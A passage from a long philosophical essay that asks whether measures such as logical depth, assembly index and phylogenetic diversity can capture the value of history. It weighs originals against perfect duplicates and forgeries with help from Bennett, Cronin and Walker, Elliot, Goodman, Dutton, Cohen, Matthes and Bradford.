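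Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, makes a similar complaint about Bitcoin mining, which he thinks wastes electricity and adds to the world's depth with no evident benefit. Vidal and Delahaye had cited Bitcoin's records as an example of depth linked to intrinsic value. Zenil also thinks that depth gives little practical guidance because no algorithm computes it. Vidal and Delahaye reply that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable too, yet approximations to it have proved useful in tasks such as filtering spam. However, a rough estimate is a weaker basis for deciding which of two species to save than for filtering spam.

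Szabo allows that objects that are hard to produce are often valuable. A part that evolution or a designer has refined for one purpose is more likely to serve another, so deep objects tend to be reusable. *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* gives the example of the vertebrate eye. If a mass extinction wiped out the genes for it, evolving it again would take a vast number of animal lifetimes. A garbage pit is easy to replace, because almost any sequence of truckloads would make an equally good one. The difficulty of replacing something is a good reason to protect it, provided that someone would want it replaced.

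### The worth of creative works

Some computer scientists use depth more narrowly, to assess art and literature. Mondol and Brown (2021), in *Computational Creativity and Aesthetics with Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the value of a creative work as its logical depth at a chosen significance level. In their example, an algebra book contains little information because all its theorems follow from a few definitions and axioms, but a reader who received only the axioms would need a long time to rediscover the proofs. As with Bennett's ephemeris, the value is the work that the reader avoids. This definition suits textbooks better than novels, because people rarely read a novel to save themselves work.

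Mondol and Brown also discuss a case from the computer scientist Simon Colton. An art lover sees two similar paintings of random dots and prefers one of them after hearing that its dots represent the painter's relationships. Mondol and Brown suggest that the story allows a shorter description of the painting, since the dots are no longer random, and that the painting is a product of the painter's life. This holds only if the painter's life determines where the dots go. If the painter placed them by feel, a description of his relationships would not fix their positions, and the shortest program would still have to list them.

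A painter could also lie. *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* (Mondol, 2021) considers a painter who gives a sceptical viewer a short program that supposedly simulates his life and then prints the painting. The viewer has no general way to check the output except to run the program. If the program takes 2^n steps for a painting of n bits, a picture of only 100 black or white dots would need about 10^30 steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

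Mondol is more hopeful about exposing a fraud, since the viewer may find a fast program as short as the painter's. Such a program would refute the painter's account of where the picture came from, but it would not prove the picture shallow, which no general method can do.

Brown and Mondol (2021), in *On the Problem of Small Objects*, point out that poems, headlines and song lyrics are too short to be logically deep by the usual definition. A haiku of 60 characters takes up 480 bits, so a program that prints it directly is never much longer than the shortest program that produces it. They propose comparing such works within a restricted class of models, which may separate good poems from ordinary ones but gives up the claim to a universal standard. Mondol also concedes that depth ignores a work's cultural context and who is looking at it. That context is a large part of why people kept many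 of the works now in museums.

### Evolutionary history in conservation

Conservationists already use a measure of evolutionary history, called phylogenetic diversity, to set priorities. The biologist Daniel Faith proposed it in *Conservation evaluation and phylogenetic diversity* (1992). It is the total length of the branches that connect a set of species on the evolutionary tree, often measured in millions of years.

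Suppose two species of lizard separated 1 million years ago, and their ancestor separated from that of a third reptile 100 million years ago. The tree has a branch of 1 million years for each lizard, a shared branch of 99 million years leading to both, and a branch of 100 million years for the third reptile, which total 201 million years. If one lizard dies out, 200 million years remain, compared with 101 million if the third reptile dies out, so a near-duplicate adds very little, as with the global goal for books.

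All three species have been evolving for the same length of time since their common ancestor, so the third reptile counts for more only because it shares less of its past with the other two. Unlike logical depth, phylogenetic diversity is also meant to reflect what actually happened, so a newly discovered fossil can correct it.

In 2007 the Zoological Society of London launched its EDGE of Existence programme, which supports conservation work on species that are "evolutionarily distinct and globally endangered". Isaac, Turvey and colleagues (2007), in *Mammals on the EDGE*, set out the original score:

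EDGE = ln(1 + ED) + GE × ln 2

ED is a species' evolutionary distinctiveness. It divides the length of each branch equally among the living species that descend from it, so each lizard has an ED of 1 + 99/2, or 50.5, and the third reptile has an ED of 100. GE runs from 0 for a species of least concern to 4 for a critically endangered one, and each step raises the final score as much as doubling 1 + ED would. A critically endangered lizard would score about 6.7 and rank above the third reptile, which would score about 6.0 if it were vulnerable (a GE of 2). The ranking has drawn attention to obscure animals such as the long-beaked echidnas of New Guinea, which partly corrects the bias toward fame.

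The original score gives each lizard half the credit for their shared branch, even if the other lizard is safe. Gumbs, Gray and colleagues (2023) changed this in *The EDGE2 protocol*, which weights a shared branch by the chance that all the other species on it will die out. If the second lizard has a 10% chance of extinction, the first scores 1 + 9.9, or 10.9. If the chance is 90%, the first scores 90.1. This is a more exact version of Vidal and Delahaye's advice to consider how many copies of a book exist, because it also considers how likely the other copies are to survive.

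Faith proposed the measure partly because he expected species on long separate branches to have features that others lack, including features that people might one day need. Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018) tested part of this in *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, with data on more than 15,000 vertebrate species. They compared the variety of traits, such as body size and diet, in sets of species chosen for the greatest phylogenetic diversity and in sets chosen at random. The sets chosen for phylogenetic diversity had 18% more variety on average, but in over a third of the comparisons they had less than the random sets.

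The results for plants are more encouraging. In *Maximum levels of global phylogenetic diversity efficiently capture plant services for humankind*, Molina-Venegas, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) examined thousands of plant genera and their recorded uses, such as food and medicine. Selecting genera for phylogenetic diversity captured more of these uses than selecting them at random. In *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity*, Owen, Gumbs and colleagues (2019) object that a few measured traits can't represent all the features that evolution has produced. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the original claim harder to test, because nobody has measured the features that matter most to the argument.

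People who value evolutionary history for its own sake don't need phylogenetic diversity to be linked with useful traits. It comes closer to what they care about than logical depth does, because it counts actual years of separate descent. But it counts a million uneventful years the same as a million years of rapid change.

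## Can a measure tell an original from a perfect copy or a forgery?

A newly discovered fossil can correct an estimate of phylogenetic diversity, but no discovery about a manuscript's past could correct its logical depth or assembly index, because both are state-based. They therefore cannot tell an original from a duplicate. The argument has four steps:

1. A state-based measure gives the same score to any two objects in the same present state.
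2. An original and its duplicate are in the same present state.
3. The original and the duplicate therefore get the same score.
4. They differ only in provenance, so no state-based measure can register the difference between them.

Even if we could compute the exact logical depth of every string, the original manuscript and its duplicate would get the same number. The same is true of any formula that combines depth with other state-based measures. A collector who values the original at a million dollars and the duplicate at ten dollars therefore cannot be relying on such a number alone.

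Location can distinguish two manuscripts, but a page's place on the left-hand shelf identifies it as the original only to a person who already knows that the original was there. If a visitor swaps the pages without anyone noticing, the shelf label becomes wrong and both scores stay the same.

A copy only has to match the original at the resolution of the scan, so the problem remains even if another reply is correct and perfect duplicates don't exist. Nobody can make a perfect duplicate of a manuscript today, and quantum physics forbids the exact copying of an unknown quantum state.

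An imperfect forgery may score differently from the original, but the difference does not show which page is the original. Suppose the forger makes one pen stroke slightly too thick. A short, fast program can turn either scan into the other, so by the slow growth law the two pages are almost equally deep. An expert who spots the thick stroke relies on outside knowledge, such as how this author usually formed letters.

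### Six ways to arrive at the same page

A page can come about in many ways. In each of these six cases, the result is the same down to the last fibre:

- **Original:** an author writes the page over several months.
- **Machine copy:** a machine scans the original and builds a duplicate.
- **Skilled forgery:** a forger copies the original by hand until the result matches.
- **Independent rediscovery:** a second author, who has never seen the first page, happens to write an identical one.
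- **Chance fluctuation:** molecules in a hot gas happen to come together as the page.
- **Re-run simulation:** a computer simulates the author's whole life, and a machine builds the page that the simulated author writes.

In the table, D is the page's logical depth and a is its assembly index. The assembly column, A, uses Cronin and Walker's revised equation with Ω set to 1. It lists A first for the original alone, then for a sample containing the original and one other page.

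The thermodynamic depths depend on invented figures. The first author made 100 yes-or-no choices that left no trace on the page, the forger made 40, and the second author made 130. For each choice, both answers were equally likely. Each history starts when work on that page begins, and the machines follow a fixed schedule.

| Case | Logical depth | Assembly index | A | Thermodynamic depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
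| Original | D | a | 0 (alone) | 100 bits |
| Machine copy | D | a | e^a | 0 bits |
| Skilled forgery | D | a | e^a | 40 bits |
| Independent rediscovery | D | a | e^a | 130 bits |
| Chance fluctuation | D | a | e^a | Enormous |
| Re-run simulation | D | a | e^a | 0 bits |

Adding a second identical page raises assembly by the same amount however that page was made, and each page contributes half of the total. Cronin and Walker treat copies as evidence that an object did not arise by chance, which is sensible for molecules in a test tube. With manuscripts, however, photocopying a page that did arise by chance can make it look like a product of selection.

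Thermodynamic depth separates most of the cases, but its ranking doesn't match what collectors value. The chance fluctuation ranks highest, because the molecules could have come together along a vast number of paths, and the second author's page ranks above the original. As with the genome, the result also depends on where the history starts. If the machine copy's history starts with the author, its thermodynamic depth rises to 100 bits, the same as the original's.

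Yew trees make the drug Taxol, and chemists can make the same molecule in a laboratory. By Cronin and Walker's count, its assembly index is 23 in either case. They conjecture that whether an object can form spontaneously or needs selection is a feature of the object itself. Taxol is consistent with this, since chemists are products of evolution too. Duplicates therefore do not refute assembly theory as a way to detect life, but they do mean it cannot show which living thing made an object.

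### False evidence and lost evidence

Physicists take the possibility of a chance fluctuation seriously. In his lecture slides, Bennett discusses the Boltzmann brain, a thermal fluctuation just large enough to form a working human brain for a moment, with memories of a past that never happened. A fluctuation could also form a manuscript with crossings-out that nobody made. This manuscript would have as much logical depth as the author's page, even though no long computation produced it.

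There is normally good reason to dismiss chance as the explanation. For the million-bit string in the earlier table of programs, printing the string outright takes 999,700 more bits than the shortest program. The odds against getting all those extra bits right by luck are about 2^999,700 to one.

In a world that lasts long enough, however, false evidence can become more common than true evidence. Bennett imagines a perfectly reflecting box a million light years across with the sun at its centre. Nobody inside would notice any difference for half a million years. Over immensely longer periods, the contents would reach equilibrium and then occasionally fluctuate into something that looked like today's solar system, including records of billions of years of history. These false solar systems would vastly outnumber the true one. People who trust their records must therefore assume that they live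 unusually early in the life of their universe, and Bennett says no observation supports this assumption.

The same doubt applies to every fossil and diary, so it isn't a special weakness of logical depth. But it shows that depth is only evidence of a past, and that this evidence can be false.

Cronin and Walker reject such fluctuations on principle, arguing that a complicated object cannot form spontaneously unless it follows an assembly path, in which each part exists before anything uses it. But drifting molecules could follow such a path by luck, one join at a time, and no experiment could distinguish an event this unlikely from an impossible one.

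The opposite failure occurs when a long history leaves no readable trace. A closed system that keeps running long after it reaches equilibrium usually becomes shallow, and Bennett explains in his slides why its true history stops being a plausible explanation. If a system's state fits in 1,000 bits and it has run for a typical number of steps, around 2^1,000, a program that replays its history needs about 1,000 bits to specify when to stop. That makes the program no shorter than one that prints the state directly. Printing takes only about 1,000 steps, so the state's depth is about 1,000, even though its history lasted roughly 10^301 steps.

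Evidence also disappears under more ordinary conditions. *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past* (Bennett, 2009) shows a photograph of raindrop craters in the dried mud of a Las Vegas river bed in 1965. Rain washed the craters away a few days later. Bennett estimates that each square metre of the Earth sends about 10^30 bits of randomness into space every year as heat, while newly formed rock can store only about 10^22. At least 99.999999% of the detail must therefore go unrecorded in stone. Cronin and Walker's claim that the past is "recorded in existing objects" can be true of most raindrops only if the objects include radiation that has already left the Earth.

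### What a deep page does prove

The slow growth law implies that if a simple photocopier outputs a deep page, its input was almost certainly deep too. The same is true of whatever produced that input, and so on back to a process that ran long enough to create the depth.

A deep page is therefore strong evidence that somebody or something did the work. It doesn't show who did it, when, or how many times the result was copied afterward. The author did the work behind the machine copy and the forgery, a second author did it for the rediscovery, and a computer repeated it for the simulation. Bennett accepts that internal evidence supports "no absolutely certain assertions" about an object's origin, only assertions at some level of confidence.

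An object can also specify a long computation without being evidence that anyone carried it out. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* calls such objects ambitious. The 400-bit program in the earlier table is ambitious because it takes 10^15 steps to run, but it is shallow, and perhaps nobody has ever run it. An author's outline for a novel may likewise call for months of work that the author never did.

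### Proof of work

Digital currencies use evidence that someone has done a computation. Vidal and Delahaye describe Bitcoin's blockchain, the shared record of its transactions, as "nearly unfalsifiable in practice". It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short string that looks random. To add a block of transactions, a computer must find a number, called a nonce, that makes the block's hash start with a required number of zeros, d. Nobody knows a better method than trying one nonce after another, which takes about 2^d hashes. Anyone can then check the answer with a single hash.

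A program that prints the block must include the nonce, which takes about d bits. A program that repeats the search can leave the nonce out, so it is about d bits shorter, not counting the fixed instructions for the search. If d is 40, the search takes about 10^12 hashes, or about 18 minutes at a billion hashes a second.

A single block is nevertheless weak evidence of work. A program can include part of the nonce and search for the rest, and each extra bit included halves the search. At s = 20, a program that includes 20 bits of the nonce is short enough to count, and it needs only about a million hashes. On a simple computer without a built-in hash function, the search program must also include that function, which may take several thousand bits, far more than the 40 bits saved by searching for the nonce. A lone block is therefore shallow on such a computer at all but the lowest significance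 levels.

A chain of 1,000 blocks is much better evidence. The program needs the hash function only once, and it saves 40 bits on every block, or 40,000 bits overall. Including one bit of every nonce would halve the work but add 1,000 bits to the program. At s = 1,000, the chain is therefore still about 5 × 10^14 hashes deep, half the expected total, provided that the hash function has no shortcut. A miner, someone who runs these searches, might find one nonce at the first attempt, but the chance of doing so 1,000 times in a row is negligible.

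The chain protects its contents because each block includes the hash of the one before. Anyone who altered an old transaction would have to repeat the search for that block and every later one.

It takes almost no work to copy a file containing a mined block, and the copy is as good a certificate as the miner's own file. It shows that someone did the hashing, but not that the file's present owner did. A miner can put a name in the block before searching for the nonce, and nobody can then change the name without redoing the work. But the named person may not have done that work, because anyone can mine a block with someone else's name in it. If the block instead identifies a manuscript by its scan, it fits a perfect copy of the manuscript equally well.

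### Comparing one object with another

One possible repair is to measure an object's depth relative to another object. Bennett calls y deep relative to x if every nearly shortest program that computes y from x runs slowly. But a program can compute a manuscript from its duplicate just by returning its input, so each is shallow relative to the other, and relative depth doesn't show which came first. Measuring both against a third object, such as the author's notebook, doesn't help, because the manuscript and the duplicate are the same string and so have the same depth relative to the notebook.

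Relative depth can suggest which of two objects came first, but only if they differ. Suppose someone encodes a letter with a random 128-bit key. A program that includes the key can quickly compute the coded version from the letter. The shortest program that recovers the letter from the coded version may instead try every key until readable text appears. Leaving out the key saves about 128 bits, but the program could need up to 2^128 attempts. The letter is then deep relative to its coded version but not the other way round, which suggests that the letter came first.

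### Scoring an object together with its records

Museums establish provenance from receipts, photographs and letters, so a second way to fix the problem is to measure the object and its records together. Vidal and Delahaye take a step in this direction by suggesting that a minimalist artwork with little internal structure may still have depth in the new relations it establishes with the world. A duplicate of an all-white canvas, hung in the same gallery, would have all the same relations except the historical one of having been first.

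In *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, Bédard (2020) proves that, for pairs of strings that meet a technical condition, the depth of the pair on the busy beaver scale is about the larger of the first string's depth and the second's depth relative to the first. A receipt with a name and a date is short and easy to produce, so adding one to a manuscript hardly changes its depth, whether the receipt is real or invented.

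Records can matter more if someone designs them to. One way is to use strings like Bennett's r and y, which are shallow separately but together reveal a deep string x. An eight-bit example is far too short to be deep, but it shows the method:

- x = 10110010
- r = 01101100, from coin tosses
- y = 11011110, which is r with a bit flipped wherever x has a one

A museum could choose a long string x that is much deeper than the manuscript, and a random string r of the same length. It could then write a third string, y, on the back of the manuscript, chosen so that the places where y and r differ spell out x, and keep r in a vault. The manuscript and r would have a high score together, but the manuscript and some other random string would not.

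But a perfect duplicate also has y on its back. If a thief swaps the two manuscripts, the duplicate and r get the same score that the original and r had, because the joint score measures whether an object matches its records, and the duplicate does. If the machine duplicates r as well, there are two complete sets with equal scores.

Bédard gives a stranger example of joint depth, the antistochastic string, which no program much shorter than the string can produce without running for an immense time. If such a string is a million bits long and its shortest program has 600,000 bits, each half of the string is incompressible and therefore shallow. One half and about 100,000 more bits determine the other half, but the computation is immensely long. An assessor who measured each half separately would find none of the depth that they have together.

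Two objects can also show good evidence of a common past without being deep. Bennett points out that when a hammer smashes a piece of glass, the broken surfaces match down to the atoms. He rejects this shared information as a measure of complexity because a hammer produces so much of it in an instant. A museum would find this kind of match more useful than depth. If the torn edge of a manuscript fits a stub in the author's notebook, the page almost certainly came from that notebook. A forger who had never seen the stub could hardly produce such an edge, although a perfect duplicate would have it too.

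Fraud becomes harder as records multiply. In the 2009 talk, Bennett suggests burying many copies of important information in stable rock around the world. According to his later slides, sunlight reflected from objects on the Earth's surface also contains many copies of their positions. This record may outlast the Earth, though nobody can reach it. If the thief swaps the manuscripts in daylight, evidence of the swap may exist in outer space. In principle, a measure of the state of the whole universe could use that evidence, unlike a measure of the manuscript alone.

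### Measuring the history itself

The last repair is to measure the whole sequence of events that led to an object, which can recover depth missing from its present state. Bennett notes that a single snapshot of a system at equilibrium is shallow, but two snapshots from different times can together contain evidence of the complex dynamics between them. Inhabitants of that world could not see this evidence because they are confined to one moment, and Bennett adds that they would not be alive at equilibrium.

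A measure of whole histories can distinguish an original from its duplicate even if someone duplicates all the records, because false records don't change what happened. But the two scores may be almost equal, because the duplicate's history includes everything the author did plus one quick copying step that adds almost nothing to the depth.

A better version would count only the work done in making this particular object, by measuring its depth relative to what its maker started with. The author started with blank paper and some notes, so the original is deep relative to them. The machine and the forger started with the finished page, so their versions are shallow. The chance fluctuation is shallow too, if its starting point includes the exact positions and speeds of the molecules. The second author's page and the simulated author's page score about as high as the original.

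This ranking is reasonable for someone who cares about creative work. It won't satisfy a collector who wants the page that one particular author touched. The second author may have worked just as hard, but the collector cares about who made the page, regardless of how much work went into it.

To apply the measure, an assessor must also find out what the maker started with, using only present evidence. If a forger duplicates the records as well as the page, the two pages' true scores still differ, but the assessor has no grounds for giving them different estimates. By contrast, relative depth and joint scoring fail even when calculated exactly.

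A measure of history also assumes that there is a fact about what happened, an assumption Bennett questions in his 2009 talk. On his reading of quantum mechanics, once every earthly trace of where a raindrop fell has radiated into space, people have "little justification" for thinking that it fell in one place rather than another. He thinks information about which of several identical atoms went where is especially likely to escape in this way. If he is right, and someone swapped the two manuscripts long ago without leaving a trace on Earth, there may be no fact about which one the author touched. Bennett admits that this is a matter of taste and that the physicist Rüdiger Schack would rather believe in the reality of Sappho's lost poems, as most collectors probably would.

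## Why do philosophers think origins matter, and is more history better?

A collector who won't accept an exact duplicate of a page an author touched needs a reason other than the page's present condition, because the duplicate shares it. Philosophers have offered such reasons in writing about landscapes, forgeries and keepsakes. Logical depth or a similar measure could stand in for what they value only if more history, or more work, made an object better.

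### Restored landscapes

Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982) responds to mining companies that wanted to dig up sand dunes for rutile, a titanium ore, and rebuild the dunes afterward. Elliot uses "restoration thesis" for the claim that a rebuilt landscape fully makes up for the lost one. For the sake of argument, he supposes the engineers succeed so well that a close inspection finds no trace of the mine. He still rejects the thesis, because people value a landscape partly for being natural, by which he means roughly "unmodified by human activity", and engineers can't restore that quality.

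His main support comes from art. If someone promised him a Vermeer for his birthday and gave him an exact replica of a lost one, he would be disappointed, and hearing that the two paintings looked the same would not comfort him.

Naturalness comes in degrees, but it depends on how far people have left a place alone, not on how much has happened there. The rebuilt dunes have been mined and replanted, so their past is more eventful than that of untouched dunes, and Elliot thinks they are worth less because of it. He values "causal continuity with the past". Even a forest that grows back unaided after strip-mining falls short, in his view, because the mining broke that continuity. A fence around a national park does not break it, because the fence prevents damage rather than repairing it.

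Elliot doesn't claim that everything natural is good. Disease is natural, and turning a barren landscape into a richer one may improve it. Andrew Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, argues that the comparison with forgery is unfair to many restorers. He distinguishes malicious restoration, which serves as an excuse for destroying something, from benevolent restoration, which repairs harm already done. This is a good objection to the word "faking", since people who clean up a polluted river aren't passing it off as anything else, but it doesn't refute Elliot's point about origins.

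### What is wrong with a forgery?

The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren forged more than a dozen works by Vermeer and other seventeenth-century artists. In 1937 a leading authority called one of them Vermeer's masterpiece. Van Meegeren confessed only after the Second World War, when he was on trial for selling a national treasure to the enemy.

Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers looked the same after he confessed as before. The writer Arthur Koestler concluded that origin has no bearing on a picture's aesthetic merit. According to Dutton, in *Artistic Crimes*, Koestler thought that anyone who pays a fortune for an original but has no interest in a copy he can't tell from it is at best confused and at worst a snob. The philosopher Alfred Lessing agreed that a forgery can be as beautiful as an original, but held that it lacks originality, which depends on a painting's place in the history of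 art rather than on how it looks. Vermeer was the first to paint as he did, and van Meegeren imitated him three centuries later. More work doesn't increase this kind of originality, because a later painter still wouldn't be first.

In *Arte y autenticidad*, a Spanish translation of a chapter from his 1968 book *Languages of Art*, Nelson Goodman argues that two pictures can differ aesthetically even for someone who can't tell them apart. He imagines Rembrandt's *Lucretia* hanging beside an excellent copy. Knowing which is which gives him evidence that he may learn to see a difference, makes his present looking training for seeing it, and changes what he looks for.

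The van Meegeren affair supports his view. As long as experts accepted the forgeries, each one altered their idea of what a Vermeer looked like and made the next easier to accept. Even moderately trained amateurs saw the difference once they could compare a group of known van Meegerens with the real Vermeers.

Goodman allows that Rembrandt's copy of a painting by his teacher, Pieter Lastman, could be better than the original. His argument depends on there being a difference that viewers might learn to see. He is right that nobody could prove two real paintings will always look alike, but a duplicate manuscript matches the original by definition, so no amount of training would reveal a difference.

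Another of Goodman's ideas does apply to duplicates. Shusterman explains in *Goodman on the Work of Art* that painting is an "autographic" art, in which even an exact duplicate isn't authentic, because authenticity requires the right history of production. Any correctly spelled copy of a novel, by contrast, is genuine, though the handwritten manuscript, considered as an object, is more like a painting. This distinction identifies the original but gives no reason to prefer it. Authenticity also doesn't come in degrees, since a picture that Rembrandt finished in an afternoon is as much a Rembrandt as one that took him a year.

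Denis Dutton argues that origins matter because every artwork is the result of a performance, and understanding it partly means knowing what the artist achieved. In his example, a listener is thrilled by a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes* until a friend tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. The sound is unchanged, but the listener had been admiring the pianist for playing that fast. Dutton thinks forgeries deceive us in the same way, by misrepresenting an achievement. This explains why some mistakes about authorship matter little. If a few decent stanzas of Keats turned out to be Shelley's, readers would not have to change their view of the achievement much.

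Dutton comes closer than Elliot or Goodman to valuing an amount of something, because he describes artists as overcoming obstacles. He reports a remark by the philosopher Kendall Walton that making the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an all-powerful God, because it would be too easy. Millions of years of erosion wouldn't be an achievement either, because nobody was attempting anything. Van Meegeren's forgeries suggest that we have to know what someone was doing before it makes sense to ask how much of it they did. He ground his own lapis lazuli, used only badger-hair brushes, studied old varnish recipes and developed a method for cracking the paint. He may well have worked harder on a canvas than Vermeer did. Dutton calls this achievement "far from negligible" but says it could never be of the same sort as Vermeer's.

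### Attachment to particular things

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen kept the same eraser for his entire academic career. In *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, Matthes (2013) quotes him as saying he would hate to lose it, even if he could get another with the same off-round shape and dingy colour. Cohen calls this personal valuing, because it depends on the eraser's relation to him.

Cohen also describes particular valuing, in which someone values a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the amount or type of value in it. Such a person will sometimes refuse to swap an existing valuable thing for a better one. Cohen admits that this conservatism is "an expensive taste", since it gives up the value the swap would have added. By the same reasoning, someone who valued logical depth in this way would sometimes refuse to destroy a deep book to make room for a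 slightly deeper one.

Particular valuing, however, concerns a thing's existence rather than its history. Cohen distinguishes the value a thing has because it is old from the value it has because it exists. If the duplicate manuscript is also valuable, it deserves protection as soon as the machine finishes it. Cohen's view therefore gives a reason not to burn the original and replace it with a duplicate, but no reason to prefer the original once both exist.

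Erich Hatala Matthes thinks Cohen's conservatism needs a further justification. Every object is a particular thing with its own history, so if that made an object irreplaceable, everything would be irreplaceable. Yet a person whose umbrella has been stolen is happy to get another. Matthes proposes that an object is meaningfully irreplaceable only if no substitute would be valuable in the same way, and argues that some objects with historical value fail this test. Suppose a museum owns two similar shards of one pot from Machu Picchu. Either may give visitors the same connection with the people who lived there, so the museum could lend one out without losing that connection. For Matthes, an object has historical value because it connects us with significant parts of the past in a way that would otherwise be impossible. Which parts are significant depends on what people have reason to care about,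 so a long list of events doesn't show that an object is valuable unless someone explains why those events matter.

Carolyn Korsmeyer, a philosopher of art, also emphasises connection, but she focuses on the experience of being near the real thing. On her view, we appreciate an old object partly for being genuine, even though we can't see its genuineness. Touch has a special role because it puts us in contact with something that was there. Mark Windsor, in *Imagining the Past of the Present*, tries to explain such experiences. A visitor to Canterbury cathedral stands where four knights murdered Thomas Becket in 1170 and feels in touch with the event. Windsor suggests that the visitor imagines the murder as part of the place in front of them.

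If imagination alone can produce the feeling of contact with the past, a visitor standing on the wrong flagstone could have it too. Korsmeyer can answer that the visitor wanted actual contact, not just the feeling. But contact doesn't accumulate the way work does. Pilgrims came because of Becket's murder, which took minutes, not because of the centuries of sweeping and repair since then.

Christopher Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* begins with a $2.3 million project to clone a dog named Missy. Critics called Missy's owners too sentimental, but Grau suspects the owners weren't sentimental enough, since people who would transfer their love to a matching dog seem to love Missy's coat and temperament more than Missy.

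A long tradition takes the other side. In Plato's *Symposium*, the priestess Diotima teaches that people love only the good, and that a wise lover moves on from one beautiful person to beauty wherever it appears. Pascal argued that we never love anyone, only qualities. If a man leaves a woman because smallpox has destroyed her beauty, he cannot have loved her, and it is hard to see what would be left to love if every quality were gone.

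Grau answers with a thought experiment in which your close friend leaves forever for another planet and an exact duplicate takes over her job and friendships on Earth. Most people would feel that they had lost something, even though the duplicate has all of her qualities. If you were the one being replaced and your friend did not mind, you would have reason to doubt that she had ever loved you. This refutes Pascal's claim about what people do love, but it doesn't show that they ought to love this way. Grau defends that further claim in his dissertation, *The Irreplaceability of Persons* (2003), where he argues that it is reasonable to value loved ones as individuals rather than as examples of a type.

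A shared past can make a friend matter more, and a friendship of thirty years usually means more than one of thirty days. What matters is the history of the friendship, so a stranger who has lived just as long and as eventfully has no comparable claim on you. *Why The Rose Matters* (2025) discusses Joseph Raz's reading of *The Little Prince*, in which the boy's rose looks like thousands of others but is unique because of "the history of their love". Its irreplaceable value is personal and gives only the boy a reason to cherish it. A number computed from the rose couldn't capture that value, because it would be the same for everyone.

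### Is difficulty like depth?

Gwen Bradford comes closest to holding that more work is better. In *The Value of Achievements*, Bradford (2012) argues that a valuable product, such as a cure for cancer, cannot fully explain why an achievement is valuable, and that difficulty has value of its own. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a summary of her book *Achievement*, Bradford (2016) defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product can be worthless. For example, running a marathon in record time is a great achievement even though crossing the finish line does nobody any good. Logical depth also does not measure usefulness, as the output of Bennett's diagonal algorithm shows.

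*On Being Difficult* (Von Kriegstein 2019) describes Bradford's view that difficulty depends on how much intense effort a person expends. She thinks effort is good because it exercises the will, a characteristic human capacity, and exercising such capacities makes human lives go well. All else being equal, then, more effort means more value. She accepts that even washing all one's clothes by hand has some value for this reason, and notes that people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better. Most of us have more important things to do than laundry, and some of those are achievements too.

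Bradford's account of achievement resembles logical depth, except that it also depends on who did the work. Suppose one person climbs Everest and another takes a helicopter, and both leave the same kind of flag in the snow. Only the climber has achieved much. But the two flags are equally deep, because logical depth depends only on the fastest plausible explanation, and either flag could have come by helicopter. Similarly, a forged page is as deep as the author's, but Bradford would credit the forger only with the difficulty of copying the page.

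Difficulty also varies from person to person. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for Bradford, but it is for Jim, who has only one arm, even if their bows are identical.

Difficulty also can't be measured by counting steps. Bradford argues that complexity alone doesn't make a task difficult, since speaking one's native language is extraordinarily complex but takes hardly any effort. As far as anyone knows, a computer that runs a program for 10^15 steps exerts no will, although its output may be deep.

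Finally, the value Bradford describes belongs to the achiever's life. If a fire destroys a novel on the day its author finishes it, she has still written a novel. Her effort can make her life better without making the manuscript more valuable to anyone else, so even Bradford's theory doesn't imply that a collector should prefer the manuscript that took longer to write.

Other philosophers doubt that effort is the right thing to measure, even for achievements. A violinist may play a very difficult piece with little effort, and it seems odd to think less of her for that. Sukaina Hirji, in *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019), argues that Bradford focuses too narrowly on the will and that an achievement can exercise any of a range of human capacities. Dunkle, in *The Competition Account of Achievement‐Value*, keeps difficulty but measures it by how hard others would have to work to compete,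 which allows for both effortless virtuosos and lucky successes.

Dunkle's version is closer to logical depth because it doesn't depend on how hard the person actually worked. But applying it requires knowing what the person did. The same sheet of paper could come from writing a great poem, which almost nobody can do, or from photocopying one, which almost anyone can do.

### When more history adds nothing

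Elliot describes a delicate carving that he treasures until he learns it was made from the bone of someone killed to supply it. The carving hasn't changed, but he no longer values it as he did. If the killer had spent years planning the murder, the extra work would make the object worse. A carving from the bone of a person who died naturally, and had agreed to this use, could match it in every detail and have the same logical depth. A measure of amount also can't be negative, so it can't count a shameful past against an object. Adding a minus sign for shameful pasts would fix this, but someone would have to judge the past first, and the measure was supposed to replace that judgment.

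Shameful objects can still be worth keeping. Matthes notes that historical significance is often not positive, and a museum may have good reason to display a pair of slave shackles. In *Objectionable Commemorations, Historical Value, and Repudiatory Honouring*, Lai argues that people exaggerate the historical value of objectionable statues, because some of them connect us only to a distorted version of history or to a myth. An object's connection to the past is worth less if what it commemorates never happened. Lai also thinks we can learn the same lessons in other ways, such as by honouring the people whom the celebrated person wronged.

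Keepsakes are a problem for measures of how much history an object has, because they are often trivial objects. Matthes quotes three environmental philosophers on an old hammer with a loose head, which one of them might treasure because it came down through the family. A stranger's hammer could have passed through as many hands and driven as many nails. *On sentimental value* (Blog of the APA, 2025) discusses Levi Tenen's view that we have reason to value such objects for their own sake when we have warranted love or admiration for the person connected with them. An objection in the post is that this leaves out sentimental objects with no link to a person. Where Tenen's explanation applies, the value depends on the person, so a hammer that a father bought a week before he died might matter as much as one he had used for forty years.

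Collectors also prize quick sketches by great artists. A defender of depth could reply that a two-minute drawing by Picasso preserves evidence of decades of practice. That may be true, but the drawings he threw away would preserve almost as much. A student's drawing that took a month would also preserve evidence of years of training, plus the month of work.

The opposite case is a long past in which little happened. Logical depth handles this case better than age does, because Bennett's ancient but uneventful rock has little depth. But an uneventful past isn't always a defect. Elliot values a wilderness partly because nobody cleared it, mined it or built on it for thousands of years.

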